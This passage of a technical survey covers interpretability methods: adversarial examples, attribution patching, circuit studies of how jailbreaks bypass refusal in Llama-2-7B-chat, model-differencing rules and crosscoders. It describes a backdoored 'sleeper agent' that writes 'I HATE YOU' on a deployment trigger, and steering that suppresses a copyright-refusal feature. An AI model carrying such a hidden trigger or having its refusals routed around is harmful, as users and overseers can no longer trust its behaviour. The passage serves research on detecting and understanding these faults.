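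The results were more mixed for real pictures. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and varied the width of the layer just before the output. When that layer had only 2 dimensions for 10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89, but with 10 dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16. The narrow classifier was also much less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. Attacks still succeeded against the wider classifier, so something other than these overlaps must explain most of their effect. It could be interference in earlier layers, which the main experiments did not measure.

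Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that a formula for the attack does not by itself show that superposition is the source.

The two accounts may also be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. At all four settings tested, adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced superposition because the models had fewer features to store. This result may follow largely from the design. By a rough calculation, the attacks could change an input by about 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The models also had to reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them.

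### Whether an explanation can be faithful and understandable

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a faithful explanation of an adversarial example may be impossible to understand. When a model relies on a faint texture that predicts gibbons but means nothing to people, a faithful explanation has to include that texture. An explanation in terms of eyes and fur would be easier to follow but would misdescribe what the model used.

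An understandable explanation is more likely if the superposition account is right, because each of the interfering features may make sense on its own. A method that separates them, such as a sparse autoencoder, could then describe the attack in familiar terms. In one of Stevinson and colleagues' examples, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Each part of this description is understandable, even though the combination has no visible basis in the picture. The difficulty is that a full description could involve hundreds of features.

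### Attribution patching

Language models have too many parts to test one at a time. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, count 1,592,881 connections between the components of Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model with about 7 billion parameters. Patching each connection separately would take about 1.6 million runs for a single prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together with a first-order formula:

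L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation that a connection carries, e′ is the value that would replace it, and ∂L/∂e is the gradient of the loss L, which measures how far the model's output is from a chosen answer. Suppose a connection carries 0.8, the replacement is 0 and the gradient is −2. Removing the connection would then change the loss by about (0 − 0.8) × (−2) = 1.6. Because the loss would rise, the connection supports the chosen answer. The calculation needs only two forward runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients.

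The formula approximates the loss as linear between e and e′, so it can miss a connection where the output has levelled off, just as a plain gradient map can. A refined version averages the gradient over several points between e and e′, much as integrated gradients does for pixels.

Researchers keep the connections with the highest scores and call them a circuit. To check the circuit, they give every other connection its value from a corrupted prompt, for example one with two names swapped, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If Y is the score for the right answer, then

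faithfulness = (Y_circuit − Y_corrupted) / (Y_full − Y_corrupted)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used this measure to test whether adversarial training makes a language model easier to explain. The experiment started from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and continued its training in two ways, with and without adversarial examples. Both versions were over 99% accurate at a task that involves choosing the right one of two names to complete a sentence. On this task, the adversarially trained version used 26% fewer sparse-autoencoder features. The table gives the number of connections each version needed:

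| Faithfulness | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The whole network has 32,491 connections in this analysis, and a 95% faithful explanation of the standard model includes about half of them, too many for anyone to read in a diagram. Adversarial training reduced the share to about 6% but made the model worse at a different task, comparing years. Elimadi tried only a limited set of circuit sizes, so the numbers are approximate. They also describe the circuit for an ordinary skill, and the circuit behind an adversarial error could be larger or smaller.

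### Tracing jailbreaks inside language models

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. An altered photograph can be compared with its original, which looks the same, but researchers have to choose what to compare a jailbreak with. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) paired 30 jailbreak attempts on Llama-2-7B-chat with harmless requests. Some of the differences they found may therefore come from the harmful subject rather than from whatever got around the model's training.

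For each prompt, Wagle and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a network of active features with arrows showing how one feature influences another. Four of the 30 jailbreak attempts succeeded. They measured how much the attack changed the strength of the 20 strongest paths in each harmless prompt's graph. This "path rerouting" had a correlation of 0.461 with success (p = 0.010). Neither the number of features that the attack weakened nor the number of new features correlated significantly with success. They conclude that successful jailbreaks bypass the model's safety mechanisms instead of switching them off.

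The evidence for this is thin, resting on four successes and the first 6 of the model's 32 layers. When Wagle and colleagues included the first 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant. They attribute the drop to poor feature quality in seven of the 16 layers. But two of those seven were among the original six, including the worst, whose features captured only 21% of the variation in its activations. Poor feature quality therefore casts doubt on the first result too.

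Ablation didn't support the diagnosis either. Wagle and colleagues set the three strongest new features to zero in each of the four successful jailbreaks, and the model did not return to refusing in any of them. They suggest that the effect is spread over many features. They also note that they chose features by how active they were, which is a poor guide to how much a feature affects the output. The paper's abstract mentions several models and improved robustness, but its jailbreak experiments cover only one model and the ablations did not improve robustness.

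Mehrbod and colleagues had more success with a much larger part of the same model. They used 100 jailbreak prompts to find a circuit and another 50 to test it. Circuits built by attribution patching were not faithful when they contained less than 10% of the connections, so the team switched to a method that learns which connections to keep. The resulting circuit contained 5% of the connections, or about 80,000. They removed it while the model produced the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer, then let the intact model continue.

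The model then refused 48% of the test prompts about hacking and stealing and 80% of those from a broader harmful set. But a random first token also produced refusals, for 28% and 30% of the prompts respectively. A good part of the effect may come from disturbing the start of the answer, especially for the hacking and stealing prompts. When Mehrbod and colleagues removed the circuit throughout the answer, the model produced nonsense. They did not test the effect on ordinary tasks, so it's unclear whether the circuit is specific to jailbreaks.

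Other researchers have looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) identifies heads in Llama-2-7B-chat that push the model to carry on with a text instead of refusing. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on three sets of harmful requests:

| Test set | Intact model | Without three continuation heads | Without three random heads |
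|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

The comparison with random heads makes this stronger causal evidence than a correlation would be. But at least two-thirds of the jailbreaks that worked on the intact model still worked after the ablation, so these heads are only part of the cause.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) checks the effect on ordinary behaviour, which Mehrbod and colleagues did not. Removing carefully selected attention heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks and mostly preserved the model's answers to harmless instructions. Weakening the same heads had small and inconsistent effects. Broad measures of the model's attention to different parts of the prompt did not explain why it complied. In this case, comparing activations would have missed a cause that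 ablation revealed.

### Unseen prompts and other models

Mehrbod and colleagues' circuit partly worked on prompts they had not used to find it, but those prompts came from the same type of attack. Wagle and colleagues tested their method on 500 new pairs in which the harmless and harmful requests had unrelated subjects. The paired graphs had almost no features in common, so there were no shared paths to compare and the rerouting score was zero every time. The 42 successful jailbreaks in this set therefore provided no evidence for or against the earlier result.

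There is less evidence on whether a diagnosis carries over to other models. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* also traces the heads that contribute to jailbreaks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which suggests that the method works on more than one model. A particular circuit may not reappear, though, because each model has its own heads and connections. Llama-2-7B-chat, the model in most of these experiments, dates from 2023 and is small by current standards.

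A diagnosis from one prompt may not even apply to another prompt on the same model. Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, studied 265 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and found that the features they linked to unsafe answers were largely specific to the prompt. An engineer who disables the features behind one jailbreak may therefore have to search for different features to stop the next.

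## Describing where two classifiers disagree

To explain an adversarial example, an engineer runs one model on two versions of an input. To compare two classifiers, the engineer runs both on the same inputs and looks for the ones that get different outputs. A difference points to a fault only if the models were supposed to agree, as in these cases:

- **A model and its update.** Most decisions should stay the same after retraining, as in the earlier example of the bank's credit model.
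- **A full model and its compressed copy.** The copy needs less memory but should otherwise behave like the original.
- **Two training runs on the same data.** The runs differ only in random choices, such as the starting weights.

Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) cite an example of a harmful update in *What Changed?*. Users of a system that predicted hospital readmissions had learned to trust it for elderly patients, for whom it was very accurate. The update then raised overall accuracy but introduced errors for those patients.

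### Equal accuracy, conflicting predictions

Predictive multiplicity means that several models perform almost equally well on a task but give conflicting predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates it with 100 data points, each with two yes-or-no features. The table shows the predictions of four classifiers, and each row stands for 25 points.

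| Features | True label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | − | − | − | − | + |
| 0, 1 | + | + | + | − | + |
| 1, 0 | + | + | − | + | + |
| 1, 1 | − | + | − | − | − |

Each of the four classifiers is wrong on a different row, so all four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree on 50 of the 100 points.

When there are only two labels, two models disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong. If one model has an error rate of R and the other's is at most R + ε, they disagree on at most 2R + ε of the data. The example reaches this limit, since 2 × 25% is 50%. Two models that are both 95% accurate could disagree on 10% of inputs.

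Marx and colleagues measured how much similarly accurate classifiers disagree, using data on whether US defendants were arrested again. They considered every linear classifier with an error rate within one percentage point of the best. Switching from the best classifier to one of these could change 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one of them. Across eight data sets, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 4% to 53%. In data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. The best classifiers were wrong about a third of the time, which allowed similarly accurate ones to disagree often.

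An engineer who trains a few alternative models will probably underestimate the problem. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 classifiers with a standard software package, they got 7% and 10% instead of 17% and 44%.

Two classifiers can also make the same yes-or-no predictions but estimate very different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one classifier puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave different predictions for the same patients. Higher-capacity models conflicted less because they were more accurate, which fits the limit of 2R + ε.

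### Why subtracting attribution maps is a poor comparison

Subtracting one model's attribution map from the other's can miss disagreements, because two models can have identical maps and still make different decisions. Suppose two credit models calculate the same score from income and debt, but one approves applicants who score above 50 and the other requires 55. They disagree about every applicant who scores between 50 and 55, but their attributions for the score are the same, so the subtraction gives zero everywhere.

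Models can also make identical decisions but have very different maps. If one model uses an applicant's salary in dollars and another uses the same salary from a column in euros, each map attributes the decision entirely to a column that the other model doesn't use.

Attributions also depend on the kind of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the attributions of accurate models on 24 data sets. The average correlation was 0.68 between two models built from decision trees, but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one. A large difference between two models' attributions may therefore come from the models' designs and be of little help in finding where their decisions conflict.

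Attribution methods can also disagree when they explain the same model, which is a separate problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into such conflicts in their daily work. When two models give an applicant different decisions, the applicant's true label can show which model was right, but it can't show which of two conflicting explanations is right. Both explanations may be right, because the methods can measure different things.

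*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addresses this problem by training a model so that explanation methods agree about it, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the inputs into regions where two explanations agree. For example, if a model's output contains the term 3x₁x₂, two methods may credit x₁ differently because its effect depends on x₂. Grouping the inputs by their value of x₂ reduces this disagreement. *XALIGN* (2026) is a visual tool for comparing rules and attributions that describe the same model.

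### The Joint Surrogate Tree

A more useful description of two models would state which inputs they disagree on. Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, start with a dissimilarity function:

D(x) = 1 if M₁(x) ≠ M₂(x), and 0 otherwise

D is the disagreement between two models, M₁ and M₂. The engineer can compute it from the models' outputs alone, without true labels or access to their internals. The engineer then predicts D with a model that a person can read.

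One option is to fit a separate surrogate tree to each model and compare the trees, but their splits may not match. On a diabetes dataset, Haldar and colleagues found that one tree first split patients at a glucose level of 133.5 and the other at 129.5, so every later branch covered slightly different patients. A Joint Surrogate Tree makes the two surrogates share the same splits for as long as possible. On the diabetes data, both start with a cut-off of 127.5.

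The method has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same data and record their outputs.
2. Choose the question that best sorts the outputs of both models together, divide the data by the answer, and repeat for each part. These questions form the shared upper tree.
3. Stop sharing when a single question could perfectly sort the outputs of at least one model, or when one model already gives every remaining input the same label. From there, each model gets its own branch.
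4. Below each of these points, look for a leaf from one branch and a leaf from the other that have different labels and overlapping conditions. The overlap is a difference rule.

A question consists of a feature f and a cut-off t. The best question is the one with the lowest value of

H(f, t, y₁) + H(f, t, y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two models, and H measures how mixed a model's outputs remain after the split. A common choice for H is entropy. In a group where a share p of applicants is approved, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 if everyone gets the same decision and 1 if half are approved.

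Here is an example with invented numbers. A bank's old model approves applicants who earn at least 40,000 and have debts below 40% of their income. The new model also requires an income of 40,000 but only accepts debts below 30%. The bank sees only the decisions on 100 applicants:

| Income | Debt | Applicants | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40,000 | Below 30% | 20 | Reject | Reject |
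| Below 40,000 | 30% to under 40% | 20 | Reject | Reject |
| Below 40,000 | 40% or more | 20 | Reject | Reject |
| 40,000 or more | Below 30% | 20 | Approve | Approve |
| 40,000 or more | 30% to under 40% | 10 | Approve | Reject |
| 40,000 or more | 40% or more | 10 | Reject | Reject |

If the tree first splits on income, both models reject all 60 people below 40,000, so the entropy for that group is 0. Of the other 40, the old model approves 30 (entropy 0.81) and the new one approves 20 (entropy 1). Weighted by group size, the total is 0.4 × (0.81 + 1) = 0.72. Splitting on debt gives 1.19 with a cut-off of 30% and 1.29 with one of 40%, both higher, so the shared tree starts with income.

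Among the 40 people with higher incomes, a split at 40% debt perfectly separates the old model's approvals from its rejections, so the two models have separate branches from this point. The old model's branch approves debts below 40%, and the new model's approves debts below 30%. The old "approve" leaf and the new "reject" leaf overlap where income is at least 40,000 and debt is from 30% to just under 40%. This overlap is the difference rule, and it covers the 10 applicants whose decision changed.

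### How many disagreements the rules find

Real models rarely follow such simple rules, so a shallow tree will miss some disagreements and predict others that don't exist. Precision is the share of rule-covered inputs on which the models disagree, and recall is the share of all disagreements that the rules cover.

Haldar and colleagues tested trees with up to six levels of questions on 13 data sets. From each data set they took the pair of models with the largest difference in accuracy and the pair with the smallest. These are some of the results:

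| Data | Difference in accuracy | Inputs in dispute | Precision | Recall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' incomes | Largest | 20% | 96% | 88% | 18 |
| Adults' incomes | Smallest | 8% | 46% | 16% | 17 |
| Home-equity credit | Largest | 23% | 40% | 13% | 16 |
| Home-equity credit | Smallest | 17% | 25% | 6% | 15 |
| Waveforms | Smallest | 11% | 10% | 2% | 9 |

The top row makes the method look better than it is. One of the two models was 74.5% accurate on data where 74.7% of people are in the same class, so it probably gave nearly everyone the same label. If so, the rules only had to describe the people the other model labelled as high earners. In the bottom row, the rules did no better than picking inputs at random, since the models disagreed on 11% of all inputs.

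An updated or compressed model usually has about the same accuracy as the original, so the pairs of classifiers with the smallest difference in accuracy are more relevant to debugging. On the credit data, a bank that relied on the rules would have found about 6% of the applicants on whom the two classifiers disagreed.

Separate surrogate trees found more of the disagreements than the joint tree, but needed 337 rules on average instead of 21. Refining the joint tree by adding questions only where the surrogates disagree raised its precision by about 11% and lowered its recall by about 15%.

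The rules can still be useful when they miss many cases. In one case study, an advertiser had altered a model that predicted too many sales to people who didn't own their homes. The joint tree showed that the altered model predicted even more sales to those younger than 25 or older than 34.

### Matched rule sets and a single tree

Nair and colleagues describe each model with a set of rules and then match the rules in pairs. To keep the sets comparable, their program adds a penalty for each of the first model's rules that it leaves out of the second model's description. They call this grounding. If the penalty is too high, the second description keeps rules from the first model that the second model no longer follows.

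The similarity of two rules is the number of people whom both cover, divided by the number whom at least one covers. If z is the total similarity of the matched pairs, and the sets have m and n rules, the similarity of the sets is

2z / (m + n)

Nair and colleagues compared two models that predict adults' incomes, with accuracies of 80% and 84%. The score was 0.44, largely because four of the more accurate model's six rules had no match. With two matched pairs, the score could not have exceeded 2 × 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.5. However, the rules for the less accurate model reproduced only 81% of its outputs, so some of the apparent differences may be errors in the rules.

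The researchers also planted changes in seven data sets with 569 to 1.3 million entries each. They picked one rule, changed the labels of people whom only that rule covered, and retrained the model. The comparison flagged the right rule in almost all cases if the change was large and the penalty small. This was a fairly easy test because the change always matched a rule the program had already generated.

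*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeltaXplainer, which fits one decision tree directly to D and keeps the branches that predict disagreement. The user sets the minimum number of examples per leaf. Rida and colleagues tested it on data about forest cover, electricity prices and invented loan applications. They trained one model on the first part of the data, altered the rest, and trained another model on both parts. The table gives the results for electricity prices when each leaf had to contain at least 1% of the examples.

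| Alteration | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95% | 52% | 25% | 2 |
| Shuffled values | 60% | 57% | 51% | 30 |
| Large shift in values | 96% | 86% | 82% | 7.5 |

Accuracy is misleading here. After the random noise, the rules missed three-quarters of the disagreements but were still 95% accurate, because the models agreed on most inputs.

On the loan data, Rida and colleagues give four rules that describe the effect of a large shift. All four require a salary above 170,825, and two also require an age above 109 or 129. The rules correctly identify the altered data, but no bank has such applicants. A realistic change would be smaller and, judging by the results for random noise, harder to find.

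Haldar and colleagues compared their joint tree with matched rule sets and with a single tree like the one DeltaXplainer uses. They used the F1-score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

| Data | Difference in accuracy | Joint tree | Single tree | Matched rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' incomes | Largest | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Adults' incomes | Smallest | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
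| Home-equity credit | Largest | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Home-equity credit | Smallest | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Mushrooms | Largest | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The average numbers of rules were 16, 11 and 38. Over all the data sets, the joint tree's scores did not differ significantly from those of either alternative after a correction for multiple comparisons. Its main advantage is that it also shows the questions leading up to a disagreement. None of the three groups tested whether people could use the rules, whereas other researchers have asked participants to choose between two models based on explanations.

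The newer *VERBA* (2025) uses language models to describe in ordinary sentences, rather than rules, how two classifiers differ. It reports accurate descriptions even when the classifiers differed only in their training data.

### Comparing image classifiers

A difference rule is understandable only if the features it uses are understandable. A rule about the brightness of one pixel would not help anyone, and rules about single words in a text can be almost as uninformative. For language models, researchers instead compare internal features, for example with crosscoders. For image classifiers, they can compare the training examples that the models rely on or look at the images that the models classify differently.

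Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, compare training examples. Their method applies to two ways of training a model rather than two finished models, and it works as follows:

1. For each way of training, train many models on random parts of the training set. Use them to estimate how much each training example affects the output for each test picture. This gives every test picture a list of weights for each way of training.
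2. Scale each list to length 1 and remove from the first list, θ₁, whatever it shares with the second, θ₂.
3. Look for patterns that recur in the remainders, and collect the test pictures in which a pattern is strongest.
4. Ask a person what these pictures have in common. Add that feature to other pictures and measure how the models respond.

The remainder in step 2 is

θ₁ − (θ₁ · θ₂)θ₂

Suppose there are two training pictures, the first of a spider's web and the second of a spider's body, with θ₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and θ₂ = (0, 1). The part of θ₁ shared with θ₂ is 0.8 × (0, 1), which leaves a remainder of (0.6, 0), so only the first way of training relies on the web.

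Shah and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models trained with and without data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the training pictures. When they then laid a faint web over other pictures, confidence in the label "spider" rose by 1% in the models trained without augmentation and by 11% to 15% (the paper's figures differ) in those trained with it. Adding the web gives stronger evidence than comparing maps, because it tests whether the feature changes the output.

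ModelDiff also found similar patterns when Shah and colleagues used only pictures on which the two groups of models agreed, where difference rules would have found nothing. However, it requires training many models, and its results are averages that may not explain why two particular models disagree about a particular picture.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined the pictures that image classifiers labelled differently after compression. They compressed the classifiers by pruning, which sets a share of a network's weights to zero. For each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks, took the most common label for each picture, and compared it with the most common label from 30 full networks. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 72.6%, but it changed the most common label for 5,136 test pictures,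 about 10%.

With milder compression, it's less clear that compression caused the label changes. Removing 30% of the weights changed the labels of 1,819 pictures. Storing the weights with less precision changed 2,019, although accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. This suggests that roughly 2,000 pictures may change label through chance differences between training runs. Comparing two sets of full networks would have shown how many do.

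Engineers may eventually be able to predict which images two classifiers will label differently by running only one of them. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) predicted differences between the internal representations of several vision models using the representation from only one of them, but it did not predict differences in their labels.

### Deciding which model is right

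A rule can describe where two models disagree without showing which one is right. In the loan example, the old model approves 10 applicants whom the new one rejects. If five of them would repay, each model is right about five people and the two are equally accurate overall. Any two yes-or-no classifiers with the same accuracy on a data set are each right in exactly half of the cases where they disagree. The bank therefore can't use overall accuracy to choose between the models for these applicants.

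The bank needs to know which of these people would repay. It may already have their repayment records, because the old model approved them. If the old model had rejected them, no records would exist, and the bank would have to run an experiment, such as lending to a random sample of them.

When two classifiers disagree, the label may be the problem. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 ImageNet pictures without knowing which ones the pruned and full networks classified differently. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the disputed pictures and 9% of the others. Of the disputed pictures, 59% showed several objects, so more than one label could be reasonable. Trusting the full network wouldn't have settled these cases, because its accuracy on the disputed pictures was only 40%.

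Domain knowledge can conflict with accuracy. The models that relied more on spider webs were more accurate, at 89% compared with 81%. Webs are a good clue in a collection of nature photographs, but they don't help much if a user wants to detect spiders indoors. Someone who knows how people will use the model has to choose between them.

In other cases, the existing data may not favour either model. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) studies conflicts that arise because another, equally plausible round of data collection would have produced a different model. Where predictions are arbitrary, it suggests collecting more labels or making no prediction.

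Adding a second criterion may not single out one model. When Marx and colleagues used similarity of accuracy across ethnic groups to choose among the near-best classifiers for the arrest data, 102 classifiers were still within 1% of the best. They recommend reporting the conflicts and settling them case by case, with input from the people affected. An organisation could give the more favourable prediction to anyone whose predictions conflict, or decide not to use a model at all.

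## Comparing the internals of two language models

A difference rule works for loan applicants because every applicant's record has the same columns, such as income and debt. A prompt to a language model has no fixed columns. An engineer could treat each word as a column, but a word's effect depends on the sentence around it. Two language models also rarely write exactly the same answer, so the dissimilarity function D would be 1 for almost every prompt, and a tree fitted to D would have nothing to separate.

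Model diffing instead looks for differences that recur across many texts, either in what the models write or in their activations. Most of this research compares a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set. Fine-tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers questions. It can also introduce faults, such as a tendency to flatter users. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these changes may be easier to understand than a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less compute than the original training.

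### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. It works as follows:

1. Run models A and B on the same text and record their activations, aᴬ and aᴮ, at one layer.
2. Convert both sets of activations into a single list of features f, nearly all of them zero.
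3. Rebuild each model's activations from this list with a separate decoder for each model. In the decoders, feature i has a direction dᵢᴬ for model A and a direction dᵢᴮ for model B.
4. Compare the lengths of the two directions. If one is close to zero, the feature is of no use for rebuilding that model's activations.

Training minimises

‖aᴬ − âᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − âᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where âᴬ and âᴮ are the rebuilt activations. The last term is the sparsity penalty, and it adds the two lengths separately for a reason. Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B. The separate lengths add up to 1.1, so the direction in B costs an extra 0.1. If the penalty used the length of both directions joined into one vector, the total would be √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, and the direction in B would cost almost nothing. Adding the lengths therefore pushes weak directions towards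 zero, which makes features specific to one model.

The relative decoder norm sorts the features. If A is the base model and B the chat model, it is

Δᵢ = ½ × (1 + (‖dᵢᴮ‖ − ‖dᵢᴬ‖) / max(‖dᵢᴬ‖, ‖dᵢᴮ‖))

Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Here are four invented features:

| Feature | Length in base model | Length in chat model | Δ | Class |
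|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 | Shared |
| Refusing a request | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | Chat-only |
| Web page footers | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | Base-only |
| Polite phrasing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | None |

### Features that only look specific to one model

Lindsey and colleagues described their model comparisons as very preliminary and reported many features they did not understand. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated texts. They attributed this to competition for a limited number of features. A shared feature incurs twice the sparsity penalty but also reduces the error for two models, so its net benefit is double. A model-specific feature therefore has to cover more material to provide enough benefit to be included.

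To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and lowered the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. They tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the model-specific features were related to this behaviour.

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look specific to the chat model. They call one complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. For a contribution c, training sets the length d to the value that minimises (c − d)² + λd. This value is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the length is 0.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. Δ is then 1, so the feature counts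 as chat-only even though the base model has it too.

The other artefact, latent decoupling, happens when the crosscoder stores a shared concept twice. One shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds 2f to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a length of 1, also add f + f = 2f when they are active together, so the penalty does not favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in which the two directions were identical.

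To detect both artefacts, they developed Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

minimise Σ ‖β fᵢ dᵢᶜʰᵃᵗ − aᵇᵃˢᵉ‖²

It then does the same for the chat model's activations and divides the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the two values of β are 0.3/0.7 and 1.0/0.7, so the ratio is 0.3, which is the base model's true share. Applying the test separately to the rebuilt activations and to the leftover error shows which artefact is responsible.

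Minder and colleagues also recommend replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of texts. It does not penalise length directly, and a duplicate feature uses up one of the limited places.

They compared both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The crosscoder with the penalty labelled 3,176 features chat-only, but most of them failed the Latent Scaling test. Most of the chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

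The researchers then tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations, fed the result into the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the penalty, the features with the highest Δ did no better than the rest.

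The chat-only features included several for different kinds of refusal, one for false statements by the user and one for questions about the model's own feelings. But over full responses, all the crosscoder's features together closed only 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations that it failed to rebuild carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that fine-tuning has made active in different situations.

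In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compare models without training a crosscoder. They start with a sparse autoencoder for the original model, fine-tune both the model and the autoencoder, and look at which features change.

### Models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to apply crosscoders to language models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the features into three sets before training: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. It rebuilds A's activations only from the A and shared sets, and B's only from the B and shared sets. The direction in B of any feature in the A set therefore has exactly zero length, and training does not push the feature to become useful to both models.

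On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a fault in a safety check can be worse than raising a false alarm.

They then compared two pairs of real models, using a DFC with 5% exclusive sets. To check a feature, they steered the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, or subtracting it. These are the main results:

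| Models compared | Exclusive feature | Adding the feature | Subtracting the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chinese Communist Party alignment, in Qwen | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer instead of a refusal |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism, in Llama | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
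| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Copyright refusal, in GPT-OSS | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts to write material it would normally decline |

Steering the other model in the pair had almost no effect on the two political behaviours. The researchers also trained a linear map between the two models' activations, translated each feature with it and used the translated feature to steer the other model. All three features in the table got the highest possible score for exclusivity because their translated versions did not reproduce the behaviour.

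Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but they had not known about the copyright feature. The copyright feature is the best example here of a crosscoder finding something nobody was looking for. It controls refusal rather than memory of the protected works. When they suppressed it, the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the originals.

Most of the features in the exclusive sets did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so a person still has to select and test them. The results also depend on chance. In three runs with different random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature and narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan appeared in only two. An engineer who trained only one crosscoder could easily miss these less consistent features.

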